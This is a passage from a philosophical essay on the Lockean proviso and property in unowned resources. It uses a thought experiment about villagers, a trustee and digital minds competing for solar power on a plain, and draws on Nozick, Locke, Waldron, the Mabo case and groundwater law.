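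The strict figures depend on the assumption that the trustee would not use the plain without claiming it. But the trustee could put up collectors without claiming to own the ground. If those collectors covered most of the plain by year 20, the villagers might find room for only a few more of their own, and their baseline would be well below 40.

### A world without the appropriator

Spafford's *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* avoids this difficulty by comparing people's situation with the closest world in which the appropriator never existed. If there had never been a trustee, there would have been no collectors in the villagers' way, and they would have drawn their 40 units. (The figures in the strict row of the table then hold without any assumption about how the trustee would have behaved.)

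Spafford mainly argues that Nozick's lenient baseline can't justify anything. In one example, a surgeon saves a patient by opening her chest, and during the operation a nurse slips a small metal sphere inside. The patient is much better off than she would have been without the operation, but that doesn't justify inserting the sphere. In another, a guest pushes birthday cake into a child's face, and the child is still glad on the whole that she had a party. In both cases a harmful act accompanies beneficial ones, and the overall benefit doesn't excuse it. Spafford thinks the lenient baseline wrongly excuses claims to property in this way. For example, a peanut farmer might fence off a field that a neighbour used to enjoy. The neighbour is allergic to peanuts and gets nothing from the farm, but he gains a lot from other people's farms. The lenient baseline allows the fence because of the benefits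 he gets from those other farms.

A defender of the lenient reading could reply that the sphere contributed nothing to saving the patient, whereas a property system is made up of appropriations much like the farmer's. If each one had to pass a separate test, there might never have been a system for anyone to benefit from. This is a serious defense of farming, but it is weaker for the trustee, because a claim made yesterday did not help create the villagers' present way of life. The benefits of the old appropriations would continue even if the new one failed.

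Immerman asks how a victim would have fared if the agent had done nothing. Spafford has reasons for asking instead how the victim would have fared if the agent had never existed. Suppose someone moves O into a doorway against her will, a fire breaks out, and O stays where she is, so that H can't escape and suffers serious burns. On Immerman's comparison, O did not make H worse off, because O did nothing in the actual world either. On Spafford's comparison, O did make H worse off, because H would have walked out if O had never existed.

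The test then needs a correction for past favours. Someone who once swept sand out of your house and later pours a bucket of it back in has left you no worse off than if they had never lived. Spafford therefore imagines the appropriator gone but keeps all the benefits and costs they had already caused. A trustee who built the village a hospital ten years ago could not use it to offset any loss caused by claiming the plain.

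The test also deals with the rival claimant who was a day behind and would have taken the plain anyway. The rival's claim would have failed too, because it would have made the villagers worse off. Spafford's comparison assumes that everyone respects valid claims and that invalid claims bind no one, so the villagers would still have had their 40 units.

Very few claims pass this test, since a claim to a piece of land fails if even one person would have gained from walking across it and gains nothing from what the owner does there. Spafford also requires that a claim leave nobody worse off however the owner uses the power to grant exceptions, and almost no claim meets this requirement. For example, an explorer claims a waterfall that is the only source of drinking water, and a hiker arrives who would like to swim there every morning. Her sunscreen would spoil the water, so she is better off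 if the explorer always keeps her out. But the explorer could let her swim once and then never again, which would leave her worse off than if nobody had claimed the waterfall, because she would have spoiled water for the rest of her life and no more swimming.

The exception is each person's own body. If you refuse to let a sick stranger have your kidney, the stranger is no worse off than if you had never existed, since there would have been no kidney to take. But sunlight would fall on the plain even if the trustee had never existed. Spafford accepts the conclusion in the chapter's title and argues that principles of equality should govern the use of everything else. Someone who thinks that Locke's farmer rightfully owned his field will probably conclude instead that the test is too strict and its baseline is wrong.

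### What the other person could have done

In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* (1986), G. A. Cohen objects that Nozick compares the wrong alternatives. To put invented figures on his two-person example, suppose that Ann and Ben each get 10 sacks of grain a year from open land. Ann claims all the land, organises the work better and pays Ben 11 sacks to farm it, keeping 30 for herself. Ben is better off than when the land was open, so Ann has met Nozick's condition. But if Ben had claimed the land first, he could have kept the 30 sacks and paid Ann 11. He might even have been the better organiser, in which case both could have had more. Nozick's condition ignores these possibilities because it compares Ben's position only with how he would have fared if nobody had owned the land.

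The objection also applies when there are more than two people. In a summary that Mises Wire quotes, the philosopher Michael Otsuka says Nozick's condition would let one individual acquire "all the land there is" as long as she paid everyone else a high enough wage. Widerquist reports that Otsuka concludes the condition should account for everything the others might have done with the land, including taking the advantages the owner took.

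Nozick could answer that Ben has lost a chance to appropriate, the kind of loss Nozick left out to stop the argument from running back from Z to A. This explains why he ignores Ben's loss, but it doesn't make the outcome fair. We can also accept Cohen's example without concluding that nobody may own land. We could let Ann keep the land and require her to share more of the gain.

On the plain, the lost chance to own could be worth more than the power. The villagers might have claimed all 100 units and rented most of them to the digital minds, who could pay a lot if each unit supports 120 times as much life for them. None of the baselines counts this loss. Spafford does count a related one, the loss of bargaining power. Someone might pay the villagers not to put up more collectors on open ground, but would have no reason to once a claim shuts them out.

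In a passage that Milburn quotes, David Schmidtz argues that "original appropriation benefits latecomers far more than it benefits original appropriators". He compares today's Americans with the settlers of Jamestown. Today's Americans have to pay for land that the settlers got for nothing, but their lives are easier and decades longer, and they have things the settlers could not have imagined. Schmidtz also points out that leaving a resource open can destroy it. If anyone is allowed to fish a pond, people might empty it within weeks, whereas an owner has a reason to keep it stocked.

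This answers the argument about the 26 settlers well, because if Z ends up richer than A, Y's taking the last plot need not have harmed Z. But it does little to answer Cohen. Ben complains that Ann got 30 sacks and he got 11 just because she was quicker, not that he is worse off than his ancestors. Some of Schmidtz's case also doesn't apply to sunlight. Collecting sunlight today leaves no less of it for tomorrow, so nobody needs to own the plain to preserve it. An owner might still improve the plain, but the villagers would gain from that only if the digital minds traded with them or shared what they produced.

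### Enough to live independently

A sufficiency version of the condition asks whether people have enough, whatever they would have had in some other world. Widerquist describes one that he calls "extra-strong". It allows appropriation only if everyone keeps access to enough resources, or enough compensation in cash or goods, to meet their basic needs without having to work for those who own things. (He distinguishes this from versions that would entitle everybody to an equal share of the value of natural resources.)

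He prefers to measure independence because comparing living standards can give absurd results. Without a property system, nobody could have a mobile phone at any price, so a malnourished person who owns one may count as better off than someone in a world without property who eats well. Such comparisons also leave out changes in people's relations with each other. Someone who used to live off open land and now has to take orders from its owner may eat as well as before but has lost the power to refuse.

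The outcome then depends on what the villagers would use the extra power for. If the winters become so harsh by year 20 that the villagers need 40 units to stay warm, versions B and C both fail from that year. If 10 units will always be enough to live on and the other 30 would only make life more comfortable, the trustee may keep the 90 units for ever.

Unlike the lenient and strict readings, the sufficiency version therefore distinguishes sharply between the power that keeps people alive and the power that heats a swimming pool. It also requires no speculation about how history might otherwise have gone. Its weakness is that it protects nothing above the threshold, so super-beneficiaries could claim almost everything in the universe as long as they left each human enough to live on independently. That would still be more generous than the lenient reading in one respect, since a world without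 property might not have given everyone that much.

### Duties that nobody agreed to

Even if every villager had more than enough, the trustee's claim to the plain would give them a duty to keep off all of it, even the empty parts. The trustee's merely using the plain would not create this duty, and the villagers never agreed to it.

Samuel Pufendorf raised this objection in the seventeenth century. He argued that seizing a thing could not reduce other people's rights without their consent, because people are naturally equal. Kant thought that one person's will could not put others under a new obligation, and that lasting property therefore required a legal order uniting everyone's will.

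Allan Gibbard applied a similar thought to libertarianism. Course notes for Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) illustrate the problem. Everyone starts with the liberty to gather acorns in a field. If someone else ploughs the field, then on Locke's theory his act takes away your liberty without your consent. Yet Locke insists that governments may rule only people who consent. Gibbard considered a stricter view, "hard libertarianism", on which only your own consent can change your rights. He concluded, according to other Pomona College notes, that neither this view nor Locke's milder one supports widespread ownership free of obligations to others.

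Widerquist makes the point with characters from the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*. If Skipper marries Ginger, Gilligan loses his chance to marry her, but his duties stay the same, since he always had to respect her choice. If Skipper instead claims a vacant lot, Gilligan gains a new duty to keep off land he used to be free to cross, because the lot, unlike Ginger, had no wishes he already had to respect. Widerquist concludes that unless ownership benefits people without property, it is a legal privilege rather than a right.

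Neither leaving people enough nor paying them fully answers this objection because, as Van der Vossen points out, it is about authority. If one person could create duties for others at will, the others would be subject to that person however comfortably they lived.

His own answer begins with harmless cases in which people change each other's duties without asking. Andy, who used to shave his head, lets his hair grow, and Beth now has a duty not to touch his hair. She already had a duty not to touch him without permission, and it now covers his hair too, so Andy hasn't made a new moral rule. Similarly, someone who takes shelter in an empty hut gives others a duty not to disturb them, but only while they are using it. The villagers are in a similar position with the 10 units they draw. Such cases don't establish lasting ownership.

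To close the gap, van der Vossen argues that everybody has a natural right to own whatever they properly appropriate, and that everybody else has always had a matching duty to respect it. When the trustee claims the plain, the claim only triggers that duty, as growing hair triggered Beth's. Van der Vossen bases the right on people's interests. They need secure possession of food, shelter and materials for their projects, and it matters to them that they can obtain these things by their own action. Those interests must be strong enough to justify the duties they impose on others.

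*Does Initial Appropriation Create New Obligations?* argues that appropriation does create new obligations. Its test for a new obligation is whether what a person must do varies across possible worlds, and it argues that appropriation produces that variation.

For the villagers, the weighing of interests is the more important part of van der Vossen's answer. Beth loses almost nothing by her duty, while the villagers lose 30 units of power a year by theirs. If the right to own rests on interests strong enough to justify other people's duties, it should matter how heavy those duties are. Van der Vossen allows that provisos may limit the right, and taking the burden into account would bring back something like Locke's condition. But a theory based on interests could also favour super-beneficiaries, whose interest in owning the plain may be far greater than any villager's.

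### Animals, digital minds and the proviso

Nozick wrote his condition with humans in mind, but Milburn argues that it protects any being with rights. He doesn't try to prove that animals have rights, but argues that if they do, there is no good reason to leave them out, and even the lenient reading becomes very demanding. The baseline is low for humans because property has made most of them much richer than they would otherwise be. Wild animals get almost nothing from property, so nearly any appropriation that hurts them leaves them worse off than in a world without property.

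Milburn's example is the Pacific islands of Kiribati, which rising seas may cover. Teima, a human inhabitant, already benefits from the property system. The lenient reading would probably entitle her to little more than passage to a country like Australia, perhaps with some money for her losses. It doesn't matter who pays, because the test depends only on how she ends up. A warbler on the same islands has had no such benefits. People would have to catch it and move it to a new home enough better than the old one to make up for the stress of the journey. Unless every warbler were moved this way, all the property that contributes to climate change, including cars and factories, would be illegitimate.

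If digital minds have rights, they have the same protection. But the lenient reading is hard to apply to them, for a reason Milburn gives in discussing farm animals. Ellie is a hen whose breed lays ten times as many eggs as any hen would in a world without property. She could not exist in such a world, and neither could any bird similar enough to compare her with. The condition therefore doesn't protect her, although she still has more basic rights against cruelty.

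Most digital minds would be in Ellie's position. They would run on chips that exist only because of a long history of investment and ownership, and a world without property would probably contain nothing like them. On the lenient reading, then, the villagers can demand at least 8 units from the digital minds, but the digital minds can demand nothing from the villagers, simply because their kind arrived too late to have a baseline.

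The strict reading and Spafford's test do not have this gap. Suppose the digital minds already exist and the villagers, hearing that a trustee is on the way, claim all 100 units for themselves. The minds are then worse off than if the plain had stayed open, and than if the villagers had never existed. The villagers' claim fails for the same reason as the trustee's. They could try to compensate the minds, but a super-beneficiary loses so much with each unit that they would hardly be able to.

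In that case neither side could own the 30 units that both want, and both would remain free to use them. But the digital minds could start at once, while the villagers have no use for the power until year 20. By then the minds might have been running on it all along. Under Woollard's rule about natural resources that people are obviously using, the villagers would then be the ones doing harm if they took it.

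## Hunting land and shared groundwater: resources without an owner but in use

Woollard's rule would protect the digital minds in that example, as it protects the villagers in version A, because each group is obviously using power that nobody owns. She says little about why use should count for so much when the users don't own the resource, or about which activities count as use. Governments and judges have had to decide both questions. Colonial governments in America and Australia took land on which people hunted and gathered, and treated it as open to newcomers. Judges in England and Texas let landowners pump groundwater that was already feeding a neighbour's well.

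### Locke on uncultivated land

Locke held that hunters own what they catch, so a deer belongs to the Indian who killed it. He notes that in England people think a hare belongs to whoever is chasing it, because the pursuer has already "begun a Property". His test for land is much stricter. People own only the land that they till, plant, improve and cultivate, and whose product they can use. Someone who has hunted in one forest all his life therefore owns the deer he killed there but none of the land.

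Locke calls land without pasture, tillage or planting "waste". He argues that great tracts of ground still lie in common because they are more than their inhabitants "do, or can make use of". He therefore thinks a family could plant in "some in-land, vacant places of America" without giving anyone reason to complain.

He also argues that enclosing land benefits everybody. If ten cultivated acres yield as much as a hundred wild ones, a man who encloses ten and lives off them has in effect given ninety acres to mankind. Locke thinks the ratio is nearer a hundred to one, and asks whether a thousand acres of American woodland support people as well as ten acres in Devonshire. The trustee on the plain could make a similar argument with a ratio of 120 to one. In both cases, the newcomer gets more out of the resource than the earlier users did, but they benefit only if some of the gain reaches them.

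Locke treats English commons differently. Nobody may enclose part of one without the other commoners' consent, because the law has left it common by agreement. He adds that after an enclosure, the rest of the common "would not be as good" to them as the whole was. This second reason doesn't depend on English law, and it applies at least as well to hunters, since a herd that ranges over a whole valley may not survive in half of it. Locke answers that land was plentiful when people first settled the world and still was in inland America.

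Locke wrote about Native Americans mostly as hunters. This picture was inaccurate, and he had evidence against it. *Locke and the Dispossession of the American Indian* (Squadrito 1996) points out that he knew of reports describing native farming and government. John Smith, writing about Virginia in the early 1600s, described tribes with precise boundaries between their lands, and early illustrations showed settled villages with fields. In southern New England, farming had overtaken hunting as the main source of food by the seventeenth century.

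### A defence of colonisation?

Some readers think Locke designed his theory of property to justify taking American land. In *Rediscovering America* (1993), James Tully examines the role of Locke's chapter on property in dispossessing Native Americans, and Squadrito credits him with popularising the view that Locke meant to justify settlement without their consent. In *John Locke and America* (1996), Arneil connects the theory with Locke's efforts to defend the colonial policies of his patron, Lord Shaftesbury. In *The Wild Indian's Venison* (1996), Arneil finds the theory consistent with two linked sets of arguments for English colonialism.

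The timing supports them. Locke was secretary to the proprietors of the Carolina colony from 1669 to 1675, and scholars used to think his involvement had ended by the time he wrote his chapter on property. Armitage (2004), in *John Locke, Carolina, and the Two Treatises of Government*, shows that Locke was revising the colony's constitutions in the summer of 1682, when he most probably wrote the chapter. More than half of the *Second Treatise*'s references to America are in that chapter. Armitage cautions that a colonial reading alone cannot determine what the book means.

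Under the 1669 version of those constitutions, which Locke at least helped to supervise, the "Idollatry Ignorance or mistake" of the colony's native inhabitants "gives us noe right to expell or use them ill". This clause excludes religion as a ground for expelling people, but someone could accept it and still think that uncultivated land was free to take.

Squadrito disputes Tully's reading of Locke, though she finds Locke's attitudes disparaging. She points out that Locke denied conquerors title to the land of the people they defeat, and never explained how settlers could take "waste" land from inhabitants who resisted. Tully applies Locke's remarks about destroying "wild Savage Beasts" to Native Americans who fought back, but Squadrito argues that in context the remarks concern despots in England. She also thinks that policy makers made little use of Locke's argument for taking land without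 consent.

Waldron disagrees about what underlies the theory. In *Disproportionate and Unequal Possession*, Waldron (2002) argues that human equality is a premise of Locke's account of property and also limits what can follow from it. A reading on which some people's interests don't count would therefore misrepresent Locke. But in *Indigeneity? First Peoples and Last Occupancy*, Waldron (2003) accepts that Locke's emphasis on cultivation contributed to his belief that hunters and gatherers in America had no title to their land.

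These readers disagree about Locke's motives and influence much more than about how his test applies to a hunting ground. *The Agricultural Argument and Original Appropriation* (2009) traces versions of the test beyond Locke, through John Winthrop, the first governor of the Massachusetts Bay Colony, and the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel. Both held that people who had not permanently fenced their land and farmed it did not really own it and could do without it. Squadrito quotes Winthrop's rule from the 1630s, which the trustee in version B could adopt unchanged: "if we leave them sufficient for their use, we may lawfully take the rest".

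### Respecting a use because it exists

Waldron distinguishes two principles that people often conflate when they defend indigenous claims. One is the Principle of First Occupancy, under which the first people to take possession of land acquire a title to it, since they did not have to displace anyone. "Occupancy" here covers almost any use, including hunting, gathering, gardening and recreation, so the principle avoids Locke's bias towards farmers. But applying the principle may require knowing who was there first, centuries ago.

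Under the Principle of Prior Occupancy, newcomers must respect the arrangements they find, however those began. Waldron writes that the native order deserved respect "not on account of its antiquity, but on account of its existence". People need stability and security to live their lives, and they lose both if every newcomer may challenge how they came to be there. The principle fits the villagers well because they are drawing 10 units of power and have built their lives around them. They don't have to show that they reached the plain first or mixed the right kind of labour with it.

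Waldron stresses that the principle that protected the Māori against British settlers in 1840 now protects the society the settlers built, because that society has become the existing order. Uncomfortably, the principle implies that the settlers' original actions were unjust but also rules out radical attempts to undo the injustice. If the trustee seized the whole plain and digital minds lived on it for a few generations, the same principle would begin to protect them. A defender of the villagers would therefore need to act early or find another principle to support old claims.

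The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone gave a weaker version, in a passage that Waldron quotes. Blackstone thought that in the earliest times, someone resting in the shade had "a sort of ownership" of the spot, but only until he got up, and that driving him off by force before then would have been unjust. Cicero had compared the world to a theatre, where the seats are common to everybody but the one you have taken is yours for the time being.

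This gives a temporary user some protection without giving them property, but how much protection depends on when a use ends. If a people hunt in a valley every autumn and spend the winter on the coast, a settler arriving in January could say that they have left their seat. It seems more reasonable to say that their seasonal use continues, as a farmer's does while a field lies fallow and the villagers' does while their collectors stand idle each night.

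### Mabo and the title nobody had recognised

British law in Australia treated the continent much as Locke had treated inland America. In 1889 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the colonies, described New South Wales at the time of annexation as "practically unoccupied". Lawyers later called this approach *terra nullius*, land belonging to no one. Aboriginal people lived there, but the doctrine denied that their way of living on the land gave them any right to it.

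The High Court of Australia rejected that view in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* in June 1992, by six judges to one. Eddie Mabo and four other Meriam people had claimed land on the Murray Islands in the Torres Strait. The majority accepted that Britain had acquired sovereignty over the islands, and with it the power to grant land, but found that this did not make the Crown the full owner of land that others already held. The Meriam people's rights had survived annexation, and their own laws and customs determined what those rights were.

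The Meriam were gardeners with recognised plots, and might have had a fairly strong claim even under Locke's test. But the court did not base its decision on their gardening, and its reasoning also applied to the mainland. In the Native Title Act of 1993, Parliament expressly included rights to hunt, gather and fish.

*Mabo* gave native title limited protection. Claimants have to show a continuing connection with the land under traditional laws and customs, which is hardest for the people whom settlers drove furthest away. The Crown could also extinguish native title by granting the land to someone else as freehold, and a narrow majority held that past extinguishment alone did not entitle anyone to compensation. So the judges respected the earlier order while protecting much of what had replaced it, as Waldron's second principle would suggest.

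*Mabo* is also not quite a case of use without title, because the judges recognized a title that earlier courts had refused to recognize. They based it on the Meriam people's own rules about who could use which land. The villagers' position would be stronger if they had similar rules, for instance about who may put collectors where. If each household put up a panel wherever it liked, the villagers would have to rely on the use itself.

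### The biggest pump

Water underground moves between properties, and for a long time nobody could tell where it came from or where it was going. The leading English case is *Acton v Blundell* (1843). The owner of a Lancashire cotton mill had supplied it from a well since the 1820s. His neighbours began to dig for coal in 1837, and their pits drained the well. The court held that he had no remedy. Under what lawyers call the rule of capture, landowners may dig on their own land and use the water they find there, even if this empties the well next door.

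One of the court's reasons was that neighbours along a river can see what they are sharing, whereas the owner of a well may not know that his water comes from somebody else's land. The judges also thought that protecting a well that might serve only a cottage or a few cattle could stop a neighbour from mining minerals of immense value. This is close to the argument for giving resources to super-beneficiaries, except that the larger benefit comes from coal rather than digital lives. The judges assumed that the only alternative was to give the owner of the first well an absolute veto, but they could have allowed the mining and made the colliery pay for the lost water.

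The mill owner had used his well for less than twenty years, and the judges left open whether longer use might have made a difference. The House of Lords decided that it did not in *Chasemore v Richards* (1859), where another miller also lost. He had relied for more than sixty years on a river partly fed by underground water, until a local board of health sank a large well to supply the town of Croydon.

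The Texas Supreme Court adopted the English rule in *Houston and Texas Central Railway v East* (1904). The railway had dug a well 20 feet across and 66 feet deep in Denison, and pumped 25,000 gallons a day for its locomotives and workshops. East's household well nearby, 5 feet across and 33 feet deep, went dry. The trial judge found that the railway had caused the loss and that its use was unreasonable, and put the damage at $206.25. East still recovered nothing, because the rule did not require the railway's use to be reasonable.

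Almost a century later, the same court considered changing the rule. In *Sipriano v Great Spring Waters of America* (1999), landowners in Henderson County sued the company that bottled Ozarka water, which had begun pumping about 90,000 gallons a day in 1996. They said the pumping had severely depleted their wells. The court kept the rule of capture. The judges observed that the Texas constitution made conservation a matter for the legislature, which had recently strengthened local groundwater districts. They wanted to see whether those districts would work. Two of the judges said in a separate opinion that their support for the old rule was provisional.

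In all these cases the judges called the loss *damnum absque injuria*, damage without a legal wrong. The railway's pump took water East had and left him worse off. The judges did not say that he had merely missed a benefit, but they denied that he had a right against this loss. Woollard would probably go further, because East was obviously using the water, and on her account that would normally make it his for the purpose of deciding whether the railway did harm.

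The rule of capture is less generous to the taker than it looks. A landowner gains title to the water that comes up the pipe but no right to stop the neighbours from pumping too. East could have dug a deeper well, and the railway would have had no complaint if he had drained theirs. In the terms used earlier, each landowner has a liberty to use the aquifer, and nobody appropriates it. Applied to the plain, the rule might let the trustee put up collectors that shade the villagers' panels, but it would not let the trustee order them off. Version A needs a stronger rule than the one that defeated East. (The villagers might get little from the difference if the trustee can always build higher.)

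### Sharing the aquifer or ranking its users

The California Supreme Court rejected the English rule in *Katz v Walkinshaw* (1903). Landowners near San Bernardino depended on artesian wells, and the defendant was drawing on the same supply to send water to distant land. The court thought that in a dry region, a rule that favored whoever had the biggest pump would leave nobody's investment secure. It held that landowners above a common supply have correlative rights. Each may make reasonable use of the water on their own land, and if there is not enough for all, each gets a fair share. Only the surplus may be taken for use elsewhere.

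Many other western states apply prior appropriation, which began on the streams of mining country. Whoever first puts water to a beneficial use gets a right to that amount. In a shortage, the earliest users receive their full amount before later ones get anything. Because the right depends on actual use, someone who needs 10 units can't claim 100 by announcing a plan to expand, and rights holders who stop using their water for long enough can lose the right to it.

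Suppose an aquifer yields 100 units a year, a village pumps 10, and a company arrives that could use all 100. Under the rule of capture, the company may pump until the village's wells run dry. Under prior appropriation, the village keeps its 10, and the company can obtain a right to the other 90 once it puts them to use. Under correlative rights, both may pump a reasonable amount if both own land above the aquifer, and the village doesn't lose its share of the future supply just because it started small. But a court would have to decide each side's fair share. If a super-beneficiary's need for water counts in proportion to how much it benefits from the water, this rule could still leave the villagers with less than they pump today.

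Prior appropriation protects present use most firmly, but it encourages people to use more than they need. A village that expects a trustee to arrive, for example, has a reason to increase its consumption beforehand so that it can claim more. Requiring that a use be beneficial limits this overuse, but somebody has to decide which uses are wasteful, and Locke's remarks about American land show how easily that judgment can favour the person making it.

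In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported on Beverly and Jeff Morris, who live about 1,000 feet from a data centre that Meta began building in Newton County, Georgia, in 2018. Within about a year, their well water had slowed to a trickle, and they blamed the construction. The data centre was using around 500,000 gallons a day, about a tenth of the county's total and twenty times what the railway pumped in Denison. A groundwater study commissioned by Meta concluded that the data centre was unlikely to have affected the well. The couple had spent $5,000 on the problem and could not afford $25,000 for a replacement well.

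The comparison with East has limits, since the data centre gets its water from the public supply, not from a well beside the house. But it does illustrate a practical weakness of every rule that protects existing wells: the protection is worth much less to people who can't show who ended their use of the well. East's trial judge could find that the railway had emptied his well, whereas the Morrises would have to prove what happened underground, against a company that can pay for its own study.

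### What counts as using something

A household that pumps and drinks water plainly uses it. Someone who walks across open ground every day also uses it, without depleting it. People may value a place for its scenery. They may also depend on places they never visit, such as a marsh that filters their water or a forest that holds the soil on a hillside.

American water law was slow to recognise uses that leave water in the stream. Prior appropriation traditionally required people to divert water to gain a right to it, so those who fished in a stream had no water right to defend against a farmer who drained it. This resembles Locke's treatment of hunters, in that a person had to alter the resource visibly before others counted it as in use.

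Colorado changed this in 1973 by allowing a state board to hold rights to water left in streams to preserve the natural environment. In California, Los Angeles had been diverting the streams that feed Mono Lake, and the lake was shrinking. In *National Audubon Society v Superior Court* (1983), the state's Supreme Court held that officials had to consider the lake's scenery, the surrounding air and the birds that fed there, even though the city already had permits. The court treated these values as part of a public trust, not as each visitor's right to a full lake, and held that the state must protect them where feasible while weighing them against the city's need for water.

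That seems sensible for scenery. If everyone who enjoys looking at a hill had a claim to keep it unchanged, hardly any unowned land would be open to use. Passage and ecological support often matter more to people, because blocking a route can cut a village off from its market, and ruining a marsh can poison the village's wells.

Measuring the villagers' use of the plain only in units of power would therefore be a mistake. They draw 10 units, but they may also graze goats between the panels, cross the open ground to reach the next village, or rely on its grass to keep dust out of their houses. These uses might take up the whole plain without adding to the 10, and they would all end if the trustee covered the plain with collectors. They would also give the villagers an objection to version B, unless the trustee left paths and pasture.

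### Reliance without a title

Angell (2019), in *Resource Rights*, uses liberal theories of justice to explain why it should matter that people have come to depend on something they don't own. Many of these theories hold that people's interest in directing their own lives gives them a special claim to the particular things their plans or identities depend on. Muslim pilgrims, for example, pray at Mount Arafat, and a similar mountain elsewhere would not do. Such a claim is *pro tanto*, meaning that it has weight but other considerations can override it.

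Angell argues that the same reasoning must cover replaceable things. Diego plans to paint one particular diamond every week for the rest of his career, while Frida plans to paint a diamond every week and doesn't mind which. If only one diamond exists, both plans depend on it equally. It would be arbitrary to protect Diego's plan and not Frida's just because she would have been happy with another diamond. A pilgrim's claim to water for washing before prayer is like Frida's, because she needs clean water but doesn't need it from any particular source.

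Someone with a claim to a replaceable thing has no complaint, in principle, if another person takes it and supplies an equivalent. East's interest was in having water at his house, which a reliable pipe from the railway would have provided. But an Aboriginal community whose ceremonies belong to one place could not accept another valley as a substitute.

Angell does not defend the liberal starting point, and says that some readers may see the wider set of claims as a reason to doubt it. One might worry, for instance, that reliance would give people claims to anything they had got used to. In Woollard's example of the remote village, the villagers' long dependence on your savings does not make the money theirs, because you already own it. The trustee, however, has no earlier claim to the plain that could compete with the villagers' reliance on it.

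A harder problem is that newcomers can have plans too. Angell thinks that people whose present resources run out may have a claim to replacements that nobody has yet used, such as Arctic fishing grounds for Icelanders whose own waters have run out of fish. By the same reasoning, digital minds whose old power source was failing could have a claim to some of the plain, and it might be as strong as the villagers' claim. Reliance explains why losing power would be serious for either group, but not why the villagers should have priority because they are already there. To justify that priority, they need something like Waldron's respect for existing arrangements, which together with reliance makes a stronger case than either does alone. People have organised their lives around the 10 units, and the trustee would have to disrupt those lives to obtain them, while the minds have not yet built anything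 on the plain.

In version A, then, the villagers end up with less than they had the day before and less than they would have had if the trustee had stayed away, so the trustee can't say they have only failed to receive a benefit. Even the judges who ruled against East accepted that this kind of loss was damage. The trustee would have to defend the rule of capture on moral grounds, and then explain why a rule that lets everyone pump should allow one party to close the plain.

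Since power is replaceable, the trustee could meet the villagers' claim to the 10 units by supplying 10 units a year from elsewhere, as long as the new supply was as secure as the old one. If the trustee could cut it off whenever the villagers became troublesome, they would have as much electricity as before but would have lost the independence that Widerquist thinks a proviso should protect. And if the villagers' dead were buried on the plain, no amount of power would replace the land.

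## A remedy found in a remote place: taking what others would have found later

The villagers have a weaker claim to the other 30 units, because they will not draw them until year 20 and nothing they have built depends on them yet. Nozick considers a loss of this kind in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*. Someone finds a new substance in an out-of-the-way place, discovers that it treats a disease, and appropriates the whole supply. Nozick thinks this leaves nobody worse off at first, because nobody else would have found the substance and the sick would have gone without it anyway.

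Nozick contrasts the finder with a medical researcher who makes a drug from common chemicals and sells it only on her own terms. However long she holds out, she deprives nobody of anything, since others can still get the same chemicals. The finder's position changes with time, because each year it becomes more likely that someone else would have found the substance by now, in which case the sick are missing something they would have had. Nozick suggests that this might limit the finder's title to the substance, for example by restricting the right to bequeath it.

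A limit on bequests only affects owners who die. A digital mind might not die, and neither would a trust that managed power for a changing population of them, so the trustee could keep the plain forever. A fixed expiry date would work better, and Nozick proposes one for patents. An inventor's patent takes nothing from people who would never have had the invention without the inventor, but it does take something from a person who later invents the same thing independently. Nozick would let that person use and sell the invention, perhaps after proving that the discovery was independent. But people rarely try to invent what they know already exists, so hardly anyone could prove this. He therefore suggests a time limit based on a rough estimate of how long independent discovery would have taken if nobody had known about the first invention.

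Nozick compares how the sick fare with how they would have fared if the finder had never found the substance. They would have been better off from the first day if the finder had left it for everyone, but ignoring that possibility seems fair to the finder, whose luck or effort led to the discovery. The trustee has a weaker case for the same treatment. The trustee can perhaps take credit for better collectors, but not for the sunlight, since the villagers already know about the plain and use part of it.

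In version B, Nozick's time limit would give the same result as the strict reading of his proviso. The trustee would keep 60 units permanently but give up the other 30 in year 20, so the villagers would lose nothing.

But by year 20, digital minds may be living on those 30 units, and the considerations that protected the villagers' existing use would start to protect theirs. Announcing the expiry date at the start partly solves this problem. The trustee would have 20 years to find another power source, or could avoid creating more minds than 60 units can sustain. A trustee who ignored the date could hardly cite the minds' dependence as a reason to extend the title, although the minds would have done nothing wrong.

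### Is a lost benefit a harm?

Nozick's time limit determines when a title should end, but not whether a permanent title would harm the villagers or only fail to benefit them, which depends on what harm is. The counterfactual comparative account compares how people fare with how they would have fared without the event, a popular baseline. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, describes this baseline as the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur, meaning the one otherwise most like ours. In that world the villagers have 40 units from year 20, so on this account the trustee's claim harms them.

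*What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) defends a version of the temporal account on which an event harms people if and only if it causes them to be worse off than they were before. This account compares levels of well-being, not amounts of power, so whether the trustee's claim harms the villagers in Version B depends on the weather. The villagers keep their 10 units, but if the winters turn harsh, they will be colder than they used to be, partly because of the claim.

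Blocked improvements are a problem for the temporal account. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* describes a boy who is recovering from a long illness and will get completely well if nobody interferes. His mother does not want him to recover and gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He ends up no worse off than he was before she acted, yet she has plainly harmed him. A defender of the account could reply that the drug made him worse off by damaging his prospects. But if prospects count towards how well off someone is, the villagers become worse off when the trustee claims the plain, because they lose the prospect of 40 units.

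The mother acts on her son's body, whereas the trustee doesn't touch the villagers. Hanna describes a theft that is closer to the trustee's case, because the thief doesn't touch the victim either. You are bringing a patient the medicine she needs to survive, and I steal it from you, so she dies. I have harmed her, although I took nothing from her and she didn't have the medicine yet. So it is possible to harm people by blocking an improvement, without attacking them. The theft still differs from the trustee's case because the medicine belonged to somebody.

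On a non-comparative account, an event harms someone if it puts them in a bad state, regardless of any baseline. On one version, the state must be bad in itself, as pain is. The trustee's claim may then have harmed the villagers if they spend year 20 freezing, but not if they only miss the chance to heat a swimming pool. Johansson and Risberg object that this version makes painless killing harmless, since being dead is not usually thought to be bad in itself. The same problem arises here, because people can lose a great deal without suffering. If a village never builds the university it would have built with the extra power, there might be no one there in a bad state.

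Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* combines the temporal and non-comparative accounts, so that people suffer harm if they are worse off than before or badly off. The freezing villagers meet both conditions, but the account still doesn't cover those who stay comfortable and never get their university.

### Batman keeps the golf clubs

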